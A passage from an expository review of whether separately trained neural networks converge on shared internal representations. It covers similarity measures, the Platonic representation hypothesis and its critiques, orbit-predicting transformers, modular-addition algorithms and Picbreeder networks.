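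Both sides agree that the symmetry of the room produces waves, and that facts about the network's targets and cells turn the waves into a triangular grid. They disagree about whether those facts reflect something basic about brains or were choices that made the experiment work. The reply is encouraging for a compact theory because it predicts from a short list of conditions whether a network will form a grid. But someone who knew only that an animal navigates in a flat room could not have predicted grid cells.

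In 2023, Schaeffer, Fiete and others obtained grid cells without place-cell targets. They trained networks to give different places clearly different representations and to represent each place the same way regardless of the route taken to it. The networks developed several groups of grid cells with different spacings, as real brains do. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of the field, describes a partial consensus that requiring an efficient code for position can produce triangular grids by itself, but that the grids of different cells then point in different directions. If the network must also perform path integration, the grids line up.

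All of these are small networks in simulated rooms, very different from any frontier model, and even in them a matching pattern doesn't establish a matching mechanism. Schøyen and colleagues reported in 2023 that removing the grid cells from one trained network didn't ruin its path integration, but removing another group of cells, whose activity formed bands, did. The hand-built network of 2008 tracks movement with cells that respond to both position and direction, and according to the 2026 review, nobody has yet reported a trained network that works this way.

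## Whether different networks learn the same representations

Researchers could derive the structure of word embeddings and small transformers because they could write down the relevant facts about the environment. Nobody can do this for all the data used to train a large language model. An easier question is whether separately trained networks end up with the same representations. If they don't, a theory that starts from the environment alone can't predict what is inside them. If they do, the cause must be something they share, which could be the world, their data or their design.

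### Two ways to measure similarity

Researchers compare two networks by giving them the same inputs and looking at how each network arranges those inputs relative to one another. They can't compare the representations number by number, because one network may represent each input with 768 numbers and another with 4,096, and nothing makes the fifth number in one correspond to the fifth in the other.

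| | cat | dog | bus | car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Network B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

*Neighbour overlap* measures how often an input has the same closest neighbours in both networks. For each of n inputs, a researcher lists the k nearest other inputs in network A, N_A(i), and in network B, N_B(i), and calculates

overlap = (1/nk) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)|

With k = 1, in both networks "cat" and "dog" are each other's nearest neighbours, and the nearest neighbour of "car" is "bus". The nearest neighbour of "bus" is "car" in network A but "dog" in network B. The neighbours therefore match for three of the four words, an overlap of 0.75.

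*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) compares all the relationships at once. The researcher first subtracts each network's average, which turns A's numbers into −3, −2, 2 and 3, and B's into −2.5, −1.5, 0.5 and 3.5. The similarity K(i,j) of two words is the product of their numbers. (If each word has many numbers, it is the sum of the products.) This gives one table of similarities for each network, and CKA measures how nearly proportional the two tables are:

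CKA = Σ K_A(i,j) K_B(i,j) ÷ √(Σ K_A(i,j)² × Σ K_B(i,j)²)

For the four words, CKA is 484 ÷ √(676 × 441), or about 0.89. A score of 1 means the arrangements are identical apart from their size and orientation. Researchers call neighbour overlap a local measure because it depends only on which inputs are closest, and CKA a global one because it depends on the whole arrangement.

Neither score is as impressive as it looks. If someone shuffled the words in one network at random, both would still average one third.

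The choice of measure also determines what counts as "the same". *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can assess a claim of convergence until this is specified. If two representations count as the same whenever some linear formula converts one into the other, networks can pass the test almost regardless of what they have learned. With 1,000 inputs, each represented by 4,096 numbers, such a formula nearly always exists. If all distances between the represented inputs have to match exactly, networks of different sizes will hardly ever pass.

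### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Most of the current debate goes back to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that networks approach one shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. A photograph and its caption record the same scene, much as the shadows in Plato's cave come from the same objects, so a network that learned enough from either should end up modelling the scene itself.

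Huh and colleagues first compared 78 image models that differed in design, training task and data. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks gave an image similar neighbours, while the representations of weak models varied more. They then compared image models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the image models.

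The overlap was small, however. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement on the same 1,024 pictures and captions with one typical pair of models. About 13.5% of the ten nearest neighbours matched, compared with 1% by chance. The evidence supported a trend towards agreement, but the endpoint of that trend was an extrapolation.

Huh and colleagues suggested three causes for the trend. The first is that each additional task rules out some representations. A network that only has to tell cats from buses could rely on fur, wheels or the colour of the background, but fewer representations work for one that must also recognise breeds, judge distances and read number plates. The second is that larger networks can compute more functions, so two large networks may both be able to reach the best solution where two small ones reach different, worse ones.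 The third is a bias towards simple solutions, which Huh and colleagues expect to be stronger in larger networks.

The argument from many tasks has the same gap as the reply to Harwood's board game. Extra tasks reduce the number of workable representations, but not necessarily to one. Huh and colleagues also accept that different senses may limit convergence, since touch can reveal an object's shape but not its colour.

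*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks align but calls the Platonic interpretation unmotivated, because the supposed endpoint is a probability distribution over events in the world, not a representation. Huh and colleagues could answer that networks converge on one way of encoding the distribution. They would then have to specify which encoding, and a theory can't predict internal structure without it.

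### Agreement by chance

Similarity scores can rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons for this.

The first is width, meaning how many numbers a network produces for each input. If two networks produced d random numbers for each of n inputs, their CKA would be about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.16 for a width of 192 and 0.89 for a width of 8,192, which are roughly the extremes in this comparison. Real networks use their numbers less evenly, so their chance scores are lower, but greater width still raises them. Neighbour overlap largely avoids the problem because its chance level is k/(n − 1), whatever the width.

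Depth also inflates the scores. Researchers usually don't know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the highest score. For networks with 24 and 32 layers, that is the highest of 768 scores, which tends to be high even by chance.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions among the pictures and ran the whole procedure again, including the search for the best pair of layers. This gave them a threshold τ that chance alone would exceed only about 5% of the time. They then rescaled each real score s:

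calibrated score = (s − τ) ÷ (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ

A raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20, for example.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of image and language models. It reduced the correlation between a pair's CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The distances to shared neighbours also differed between networks. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are close to which, and named this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

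In October 2026, Shi and colleagues replied that the correction can remove a real trend. The threshold comes from the pair of layers that scores highest on shuffled data, which may not be the pair that really agrees. Suppose one pair has a real score of 0.60 and a chance level of 0.10, and another has 0.50 for both. The second pair sets the threshold at 0.50, so the calibrated maximum is only 0.20. Calibrating the first pair alone would give 0.56.

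In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibrating the maximum changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. Shi and colleagues could predict this drop from the features of each model separately. When they compared fixed layers instead, either halfway through the network or at the end, calibration didn't reverse the trend. They claim only that Gröger and colleagues haven't ruled out global convergence. Because the trend depends on the choice of layers, it is weak evidence for or against global convergence.

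### Broad categories and fine detail

Even the agreement about neighbours may be only approximate. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the best match for a photograph of a car may be some other vehicle, because nothing closer is available. In a collection of millions, an image model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so their matches differ even though both are sensible.

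Koepke and colleagues measured this effect by enlarging the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million. The overlap between an image model and a language model fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. When they instead defined the neighbourhood as the nearest 1% of items, the overlap was stable. Image and language models therefore seem to share broad categories but not the order of items within them.

Shi and colleagues point out that the nearest ten items in a larger collection are closer to the original, so at least part of the fall in overlap comes from a change of scale. Koepke and colleagues also describe their test as a finer one. But pairs of models of the same kind kept an overlap of 35% to 62% under the same change of scale, so the fine-grained disagreement between image and language models is not only an artefact of the measure.

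Longer captions didn't remove the disagreement between image and language models. Koepke and colleagues tested captions of up to 500 words, and agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. A comparison of how the networks ranked all the distances between pictures put agreement between image and language models at only 51–58% of the agreement between two image models. CKA put it at 83–92%. CKA gives higher scores because a few broad directions of variation dominate it. In this test, three directions supplied 80% of its weight.

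The link between a language model's ability and its similarity to image models has also weakened. Recent language models that do better on tests of knowledge and reasoning are no longer more similar to image models, although the link partly holds for tests closer to predicting text. All these studies use models with public weights, so they don't show whether the strongest commercial models have converged further.

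*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the important distinction is between relationships and distances, not between local and global structure. To measure global relationships, the paper finds each network's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and counts the links that two networks share. In the four-word example, both networks link "cat" to "dog", "dog" to "bus" and "bus" to "car", so their trees match completely, although their neighbour overlap is only 0.75.

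On image and language models, You and colleagues found that agreement about these links survived calibration and generally increased with the models' capacity. They then gave each shared link a weight that depended on how well the networks agreed about its length. If D_A and D_B are the two lengths, after adjusting for overall scale, the weight is

w = exp(−|log D_A − log D_B| ÷ τ)

where a smaller τ makes the test stricter. (This τ has nothing to do with the threshold above.) As the test became stricter, the scores fell and the trend with capacity flattened, for neighbours and trees alike. The strictest setting is very demanding, though. A difference of 1% between the lengths gives a weight of 0.99 when τ is 1, 0.37 when it is 0.01, and practically zero at the strictest value, 0.0001. Networks trained on finite data would probably fail that last test even if they were converging.

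The evidence for global agreement is also less independent of local agreement than it appears. Every minimum spanning tree links each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links that image and language models shared. The models shared more of the remaining links than chance would predict, but no trend with model size has been established.

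*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) offers an explanation for this pattern. In their model, each thing has a few attributes, and a network represents it by adding up one direction for each attribute. Different networks use the same attributes but give them different weights and directions. "Cat" and "dog" might share "animal", "furry" and "pet", while "cat" and "wolf" share only the first two. Most reasonable weights will put "cat" closer to "dog" than to "wolf", but how much closer depends on the network.

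To test this, they used sparse autoencoders to extract attribute-like features from many models. These features often matched more closely across image and language models than the models' original activity did. Language models and text embedding models (which turn a passage into a single list of numbers) also agreed more about common words than about rare ones. The results fit an error that shrinks with the square root of a word's frequency, so a word four times as common has about half the error. This suggests that some of the disagreement comes from a shortage of data and would shrink with more data.

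If this model is right, a compact theory could have two parts. One would be a table of things and their attributes, derived from the environment, and the other would be the weights, derived from facts about the learner. Researchers currently get the attributes by looking inside trained networks, but the theory would have to predict them beforehand.

### Networks that have learned nothing

If networks are converging on reality, training should make them more alike. Usama and Chang (2026) found the opposite in *Convergence Without Understanding*. They gave 14 language models from eight families 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, and compared the models' activity at the end of each problem. They then repeated this with untrained versions of the models, which had random weights.

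| Measure | Trained models | Untrained models |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.612 | 0.864 |
| Overlap of the five nearest neighbours | 0.435 | 0.592 |

Usama and Chang concluded that the transformer design makes networks similar before training, and that training then makes them less similar. The CKA scores are weak evidence for this because they are not corrected for width. With 800 inputs, two networks of width 3,072 would score about 0.79 even if their activations were random numbers. The neighbour overlap is stronger evidence, since its chance level here is below 1%.

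A likely explanation is that untrained networks can still detect shared words. A network with random weights mixes a problem's words together but preserves some information about which words the problem contains. Two such networks would both tend to represent two problems about trains and speeds as similar, without having learned anything about trains.

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* reports results that fit this explanation. It compares two language models on short concepts that share hardly any wording. CKA similarity was again far higher before training (0.81–0.82) than after (less than 0.02). The paper attributes this to a few extremely large values in the trained networks that dominate the calculation. Neighbour overlap instead rose from 0.05–0.06 before training to 0.18–0.30 afterwards. This is only one pair of models, but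 it suggests that training does create agreement about meaning, and that agreement about wording can obscure this in tests on longer texts.

Usama and Chang also had results that don't depend on untrained networks. The models' representations were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (a CKA of 0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830), except in mathematics, perhaps because there are fewer ways to do a calculation correctly. Similarity also fell from 0.875 in the earlier layers to 0.274 in the later ones, where the models prepare their answers. So a high similarity score doesn't show that networks have understood something, and a theory based on shared representations might cover how networks take in a problem but not how they solve it.

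### Moving information between networks

Similarity scores don't show whether one network could use another's representations. A more direct test is to move some internal activity from one network to another and observe the effect on the second network.

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer* describes a small network trained to convert one model's whole internal state on reading a question into the corresponding state of another model. For three pairs of models that generate text one token at a time, the converted state matched the right question out of 20 in 45–50% of cases, against 5% by chance. For a fourth pair, which included a model with a different type of attention, the matches were no better than chance.

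Inserting the converted states into the receiving model while it was writing had a detectable effect for only one of the three pairs. In that pair, the text matched the original question in 7 of 30 trials, and never when the inserted state came from a different question. Even in the matching trials, the text was usually only loosely related to the question. For example, a state from a question about the square of nine led to a calculation of a triangle's area. The models were small and the trials few, so the failures may reflect the method, but they do show that good similarity scores don't guarantee that a transfer will work.

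Other transfers have been much more successful. In 2025, Jha and colleagues trained a translator between the representations of different text embedding models, using a collection of embeddings from each model but no information about which ones matched. The translator learned to produce output that resembled the other model's embeddings, and to recover the original embedding when it translated there and back. The best translations had a cosine similarity of about 0.92 to the correct embedding, where 1 means that both point in the same direction.

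The method depends on the overall shape of the two collections. Someone could line up two unlabelled star charts, one of them rotated, by matching their patterns, but not if the stars were spread evenly or the charts showed different skies. Successful translation is therefore evidence that text models share more than local neighbourhoods. This is consistent with Koepke and colleagues' finding of much stronger agreement within one kind of data than between text and images.

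In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) moved representations of single words between text and images. For each word, they calculated the direction in a network's activity that most increases the network's tendency to output that word, averaged over many contexts. They then looked for a rotation that turns one network's directions into another's. This is a strict requirement because a rotation can't stretch or bend anything, so it preserves all the angles between the words' directions.

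Researchers fitted a rotation on the representations of 1,446 words, then used it to transfer representations of other words from a language model trained only on text to a model that answers questions about pictures. When they added the rotated difference between the language model's representations of "elephant" and "dog" to the second model's activity as it processed a photograph of a dog, it answered that the picture showed an elephant. Between language models, rotations achieved 92% of the effect of the best linear map, which can also stretch the representations.

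Murphy and Brostow also measured CKA between these directions in language models from different families. They used a version that corrects for width and compared layers at matching depths instead of searching for the best pair. The score rose from 0.50 in the first layers to 0.78 in the late ones, and was almost zero when they shuffled the words. This is better evidence of global agreement than the disputed scores for pictures and captions. However, as models grew, the score levelled off above about a billion parameters. The measurement also concerns how networks produce words, which may be easier to share than a network's full state after it has processed a question.

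If two networks' representations differ only by a rotation, a compact theory would need to predict only the angles between concepts, not the individual numbers, which depend on chance details of training.

### Shared data or a shared world

Text models may agree because they all learned from human writing. Koepke and colleagues likewise think overlapping internet data is enough to explain why image and language models agree on broad categories.

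Murphy and Brostow studied 19 image classifiers trained without any text. They used some of the classifiers' categories to fit rotations between the classifiers' representations and a language model's. They could then steer the classifiers towards other categories using directions from the language model, and steer the language model using directions from the classifiers. Shared wording can't explain this result, but shared human interests might, since people took the photographs and chose the 1,000 categories.

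In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict how a simulated scene will change after an action, such as pushing a block or moving a rope. Each network passed its images through one of several existing image models, which stayed fixed, to a predictor. The predictors were all transformers of the same design. After one pass through the training data, the predictors' representations were usually less alike than those of the image models. Over the next nine passes, many became more alike. They did not generally become more like those of their own image models, so learning to predict the same world seems to have made them more alike.

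One group of predictors, which received images from ResNet, an older, non-transformer kind of network, never converged. Li and colleagues attribute the lack of convergence to ResNet's design, but these predictors were also the worst at planning in most of the tasks. Under the original hypothesis, weak networks should differ, so the result doesn't show that two equally good networks of different designs would fail to converge.

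Li and colleagues also joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another through a small trained adapter. In a simple maze, the combined networks reached the goal in 72–90% of trials. In a harder task with a wall, the best combinations succeeded in 62–64% of trials, while two whose first layers came from the weakest of the three original planners succeeded in 2% and 0%.

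Similarities between networks are hardest to attribute to human culture when the networks model matter. In 2025, Edamadaka and colleagues compared nearly 60 models that predict the properties of molecules, materials and proteins. Some models take chemical formulas as text, while others take graphs of bonds or the positions of atoms in space. Their representations were strongly aligned, even for models trained on different datasets. Models that predict the forces between atoms became more alike as they became more accurate.

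This agreement has a limit that resembles the results of Usama and Chang. On structures very different from their training data, nearly all the models produced similar representations that contained little information. The representations were alike because none of the models could tell the structures apart. A researcher who finds that two networks agree therefore also has to check that their representations are good enough to make accurate predictions.

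| Networks compared | What they still have in common | What their agreement offers a compact theory |
|---|---|---|
| Text embedding models | Web text and similar designs | Findings about one model may carry over to others, but they may be findings about the web |
| Language models and image classifiers | People's choice of subjects and categories, and the transformer design | Some concepts of objects don't depend on wording, though they may depend on human interests |
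| World models with different image inputs | The same simulated recordings and the same predictor design | Learning to predict can bring representations together, but the theory may need to include the learner's input |
| Models of molecules and materials | The laws of physics and scientists' choice of what to study | A theory could start from physics, at least for the kinds of matter the models know well |

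These comparisons don't show what the shared representations stand for. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate this with a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state becomes active when a network sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in bad light. The state might stand for dogs and sometimes be mistaken, or it might stand for "a dog or a badly lit horse". Two networks with states that respond this way would get a perfect similarity score on either reading. Landau and Keren think researchers have to find out how the rest of the network uses the state. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) adds that networks could share representations for which people have no concept.

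Deriving concepts from the environment could help with Fodor's problem, because researchers would start with dogs, horses and lighting and predict how a good learner would tell the animals apart. They could then check whether an internal state behaves as the predicted concept of "dog" should, including in bad light.

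## Whether accurate prediction requires the same internal model

The inference from shared abstractions to a compact theory assumes a learner that predicts well has found the world's compact structure. But if two very different internal models can predict equally well, the environment alone doesn't determine which one a learner acquires. Similarity scores between networks can't show whether accurate prediction requires the same model, since networks may be alike for reasons unrelated to how well they predict. Mathematicians have worked out some conditions under which equal predictions guarantee equal representations, and researchers have compared accurate networks trained on planetary orbits, clock arithmetic and pictures.

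### When equal predictions fix the representation

A model is *identifiable* if its predictions determine its internal quantities. The earlier two-weight network is not identifiable because its outputs depend only on the product of its weights, which doesn't determine the individual weights.

The final step of a language model is better behaved. The network turns the text so far, x, into a list of M numbers, f(x), and each possible next token y has a list of its own, g(y). Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score, f(x)·g(y). The model's probability for y is then

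p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) ÷ Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum runs over all tokens y′.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, start from an earlier theorem about models of this form. If two of them use lists of the same length and give exactly the same probabilities for every text and token, then f(x) = A f′(x), where A is a fixed table of numbers that converts one model's representation into the other's and can be reversed. The proof compares each token with a reference token y₀:

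log [p(y | x) ÷ p(y₀ | x)] = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

Each token gives one linear equation for f(x), so M suitable tokens are enough to find all M numbers. The second model must satisfy equations with the same left-hand sides, so its numbers are linear mixtures of the first model's. Suitable tokens are easy to find in practice. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens, while M is on the order of a thousand.

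This theorem partly supports the inference, but it covers only the last layer. The table A can stretch a representation as well as rotate it, so the angles between concepts may differ between the two models.

### Nearly equal predictions

Separately trained networks never make exactly the same predictions, so the theorem is useful only if a similar result holds when their predictions are close. Suppose two classifiers receive a photograph of a car, and both give "car" a probability of 99.99%. One gives "truck" nine times the probability of "horse", and the other does the reverse. The KL divergence between their predictions is only about 0.00025 bits, but the first may represent cars as close to trucks and the second as close to horses.

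Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models can have quite different representations however small the KL divergence between their predictions is. They took a model that arranges its categories in clusters and built a second one with the same clusters in a different order. They then made both models more confident by increasing the length of the vectors g(y) from 3 to 18. The KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but a score for how closely a linear formula could relate the two representations stayed at or below 0.001, where 1 is a perfect match. So when each input has one correct label, two networks can both get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible training error and still represent the data quite differently.

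They found something similar with image classifiers trained on photographs in ten categories. In one classifier's internal representation, trucks lay between cars and ships, while in another's they lay between cars and horses. The two had almost the same test error (1.19 and 1.18), but the KL divergence between their predictions was about 1.1, so the example shows only that classifiers can perform equally well with different internal representations. The classifiers also represented each photograph with only two numbers, far fewer than a normal network uses.

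Nielsen and colleagues obtained a better guarantee by defining a stricter distance, which depends on the logarithms of the probabilities and so also counts disagreements about very unlikely answers. If two models are within ε of each other by this measure, their representations differ by at most 2Mε on a scale from 0 to 1. This bound is informative only when ε is below 0.25 for M = 2, or below 0.0005 for M = 1,000.

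The difference between the two measures matters in distillation, where engineers train one network to imitate another's probabilities. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) found that a network trained with KL divergence can match its teacher's predictions while losing concepts that researchers could read from the teacher with a linear formula. Training the network to match the scores underlying the probabilities preserved more of these concepts. A theory that derives internal structure from good prediction would therefore have to specify how to measure prediction quality, and KL divergence, the usual measure, is too weak.

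### Predicting orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler showed in the early 17th century that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law.

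A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position of each sun and its planets in simulated solar systems. Its training data covered 10 million of these systems, with positions recorded at regular intervals, and totaled 20 billion tokens. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems that were not in the training data.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the network a little further on new tasks and examined how it extrapolated. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine how they move next. A network that already organised orbits by these quantities should easily learn a simple function of them from a few examples. In 100 such tests, the network often gave similar answers for systems in very different states, and different answers for systems in similar states.

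When the researchers gave the network 1% of the true gravitational forces in our solar system, it also predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that described its answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is a mass. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

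The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the network. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but a light planet and one ten times heavier follow nearly the same orbit if they start at the same place with the same velocity. The recorded positions therefore contain little information about planetary masses, which the comparison model received directly. This could explain why the network got the masses wrong, but three of the five formulas also left out distance, which the positions do reveal.

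The same researchers found a similar weakness in networks trained on 20 million games of Othello. About 90% of the networks' top-ranked moves were legal. When the researchers trained a network further to report the position of every piece, it often made mistakes, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. Two boards can allow the same moves now and different ones later, so an ideal predictor of the whole game would have to distinguish them. The small transformers of Shai and colleagues did retain such distinctions. The two kinds of test may measure different things, since a network can presumably store a distinction without relying on it when it learns something new.

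### Kepler's model and Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the orbit network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. Neighbouring bins were about two million kilometres apart, but the network began training with no information about which bins were neighbours, and it never fully learned how the bins were arranged. The best linear formula for recovering a coordinate from the network's representation of its bin had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds.

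More data helps, but slowly. In a simpler test with a single coordinate, Liu and colleagues found that the error in the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 ÷ D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map.

They avoided the problem by giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. But small errors then built up when the network predicted many steps ahead, and its planets fell into the sun or flew off into space. Adding a moderate amount of random noise to the training inputs made the network much better at recovering from its own errors. With both changes, it predicted orbits more accurately than the best networks that used bins, but it still didn't represent force precisely.

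The final change was to shorten the network's memory. Newton's laws require only two recent positions to predict the next one, if the time step Δt is short:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

Here r is the planet's position and a is its acceleration, which gravity determines. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, so a network that receives only two positions has to calculate something like the third term to do better. A network that receives 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

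| | Network receives 2 positions | Network receives 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| How well a linear formula recovers the force (R²) | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| How well a linear formula recovers the shape of the ellipse (R²) | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| Accuracy over many steps | Lower | Higher |

Both networks learned from the same simulated orbits, and the length of their memory determined which model each formed. Liu and colleagues chose a memory of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's laws. Someone who knew only the orbits would have had no reason to choose it, especially since it made the predictions worse.

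Liu and colleagues describe the network with the longer memory as a curve-fitter and the other as a physicist. However, the curve-fitter did well by the standards of the natural abstraction hypothesis. The shape of the ellipse stays the same throughout the orbit, and one can infer it from any reasonably long stretch of the path. It therefore resembles the total energy of a gas and comes close to satisfying the redundancy condition for a natural latent. The force, by contrast, changes from moment to moment. The law of gravity never varied in the training data, so it had zero information entropy, and a network that tracked only what varied would not have tracked the law.

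The choice of model would matter in a new situation. If a second star passed close by, the planet would leave its ellipse, but Newton's law would still give the right acceleration. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based network to predict such cases better, but they examined their networks with linear formulas and didn't repeat Vafa and colleagues' tests.

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) also found that the language model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations. Eleven models ran their own experiments in 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics, such as hidden particles or a force that periodically changes sign. The models had to explain the law in words and write a program that predicted the motion.

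### Two ways to add on a clock face

On a clock face, 10 + 3 = 1. Addition that wraps around like this is called modular addition, and small networks learn to do it without error. The arithmetic is simple enough for researchers to work out how a network does it, but they have disagreed about whether all networks use the same method.

According to *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), studies of modular addition regularly find that networks place the numbers on a circle. In early 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues described a network that adds two numbers by adding their angles. On a clock face, for example, each hour is 30° further round, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is a full turn plus 30°, so the answer is 1.

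Later that year, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported a second method in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They called the first method the clock algorithm and the second the pizza algorithm, because the second uses the inside of the circle. It finds the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle and doubles that point's angle.

| Numbers to add | Their angles | Direction of the halfway point | Direction doubled | Distance from the centre |
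|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 1 | 0° and 30° | 15° | 30° | 0.97 |
| 10 and 3 | 300° and 90° | 15° | 30° | 0.26 |
| 9 and 4 | 270° and 120° | 195° | 390°, or 30° | 0.26 |
| 7 and 6 | 210° and 180° | 195° | 390°, or 30° | 0.97 |

These pairs all add up to 1, and their halfway points all lie on one line through the centre. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. For example, 1 and 7 add up to 8, and 2 and 8 add up to 10, but both pairs have their halfway point at the centre.

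The two algorithms give each possible answer c a score:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

On a clock face, w is 30°. Both scores are highest for the right answer, but the extra factor in the pizza score makes it weak when a and b are nearly opposite. Networks compensate by using several circles that order the numbers differently, so numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. In a pizza network that added numbers modulo 59, one circle gave the right answer 33% of the time, and three circles gave it 91%.

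Zhong and colleagues changed which algorithm a network learned by changing its design while keeping the training task the same. The clock algorithm has to multiply quantities, which attention makes easy. When they weakened the attention mechanism, networks switched to the pizza algorithm, and wider networks switched sooner. Among networks that answered correctly, only about a third of the one-layer ones and about a tenth of the deeper ones passed a strict test for circular representations.

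### Whether the two methods are one

Two papers from 2025 argue that these differences are more superficial than they look. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues) compares the networks' method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits one problem in modular arithmetic into smaller ones. For example, to add 10 and 3 on a clock face, someone could work with remainders after division by 3 and by 4. Dividing each number by 3 leaves remainders of 1 and 0, which add up to 1. Dividing each by 4 leaves 2 and 3, which add up to 5, and 5 divided by 4 leaves 1. The only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 1 in both cases is 1, so 10 plus 3 is 1 on the clock face.

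The networks use an approximate version, in which each circle narrows the answer to a group of candidates and several circles together single out one. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and trained networks of several designs followed this pattern. At this level of description, the clock and pizza algorithms are two ways of implementing the same method.

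Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and argued that trained networks don't use the clock algorithm. Their argument starts from earlier evidence that the input to each neuron in the first layer has roughly the form

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ are shifts that the neuron acquires in training. They proved that if the two shifts are equal in every neuron, the neurons for one circle together represent the pair (a, b) as a point on a flat disc, as in the pizza algorithm. If the shifts are independent, the neurons represent the pair as a point on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Neither case gives the clock algorithm's circle.

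Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then examined hundreds of trained networks. Those with normal attention and those with constant attention nearly always had matching shifts and formed discs. This was true even of a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the clock algorithm. Networks formed a torus when their design placed the representations of a and b side by side instead of adding them. Since a disc is a flattened version of the torus, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues regard all these networks as one family.

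If they are right, two facts are enough to predict the first layer's structure: that the task is modular addition, and whether the network's design adds the inputs or keeps them separate. That would support a compact theory, though the theory would still have to include a fact about the learner. The result covers only the network designs they studied, and doesn't explain the many non-circular networks of 2023.

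A theory of this kind also can't predict which circles a network will use. Multiplying every number by 17 and wrapping round at 59 changes the order of the numbers on the circle, but all the sums remain correct. The task therefore determines the set of 29 possible circles but gives no reason to prefer one to another. A network that uses three circles could use any of 3,654 combinations, and which one it uses depends on its random starting weights.

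### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of networks that produce the same picture. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture was drawn by a small network that calculated the colour of each pixel from its coordinates. Visitors chose the pictures they liked from a set of 15, and the site made new ones by randomly altering the networks behind them. After many generations, one line of networks produced a picture of a skull.

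Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent to train a second network of the same design, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull. The pictures look identical, but the networks are very different inside. In the bred network, the left and right halves of the skull share the same machinery from the early layers on, and changing a single weight can open the mouth or close an eye. In the trained network, the twelve layers contain irregular patches that combine into a symmetrical picture only at the output, and changing any weight distorts the skull. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes the same contrast between two networks that draw a butterfly.

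Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because separate parts handle what one part could, such as the two halves of a face, and entangled because features that should be independent interfere with each other. They call the opposite a *unified factored representation*. They hypothesize that ordinary training tends to produce the fractured kind, even in large models.

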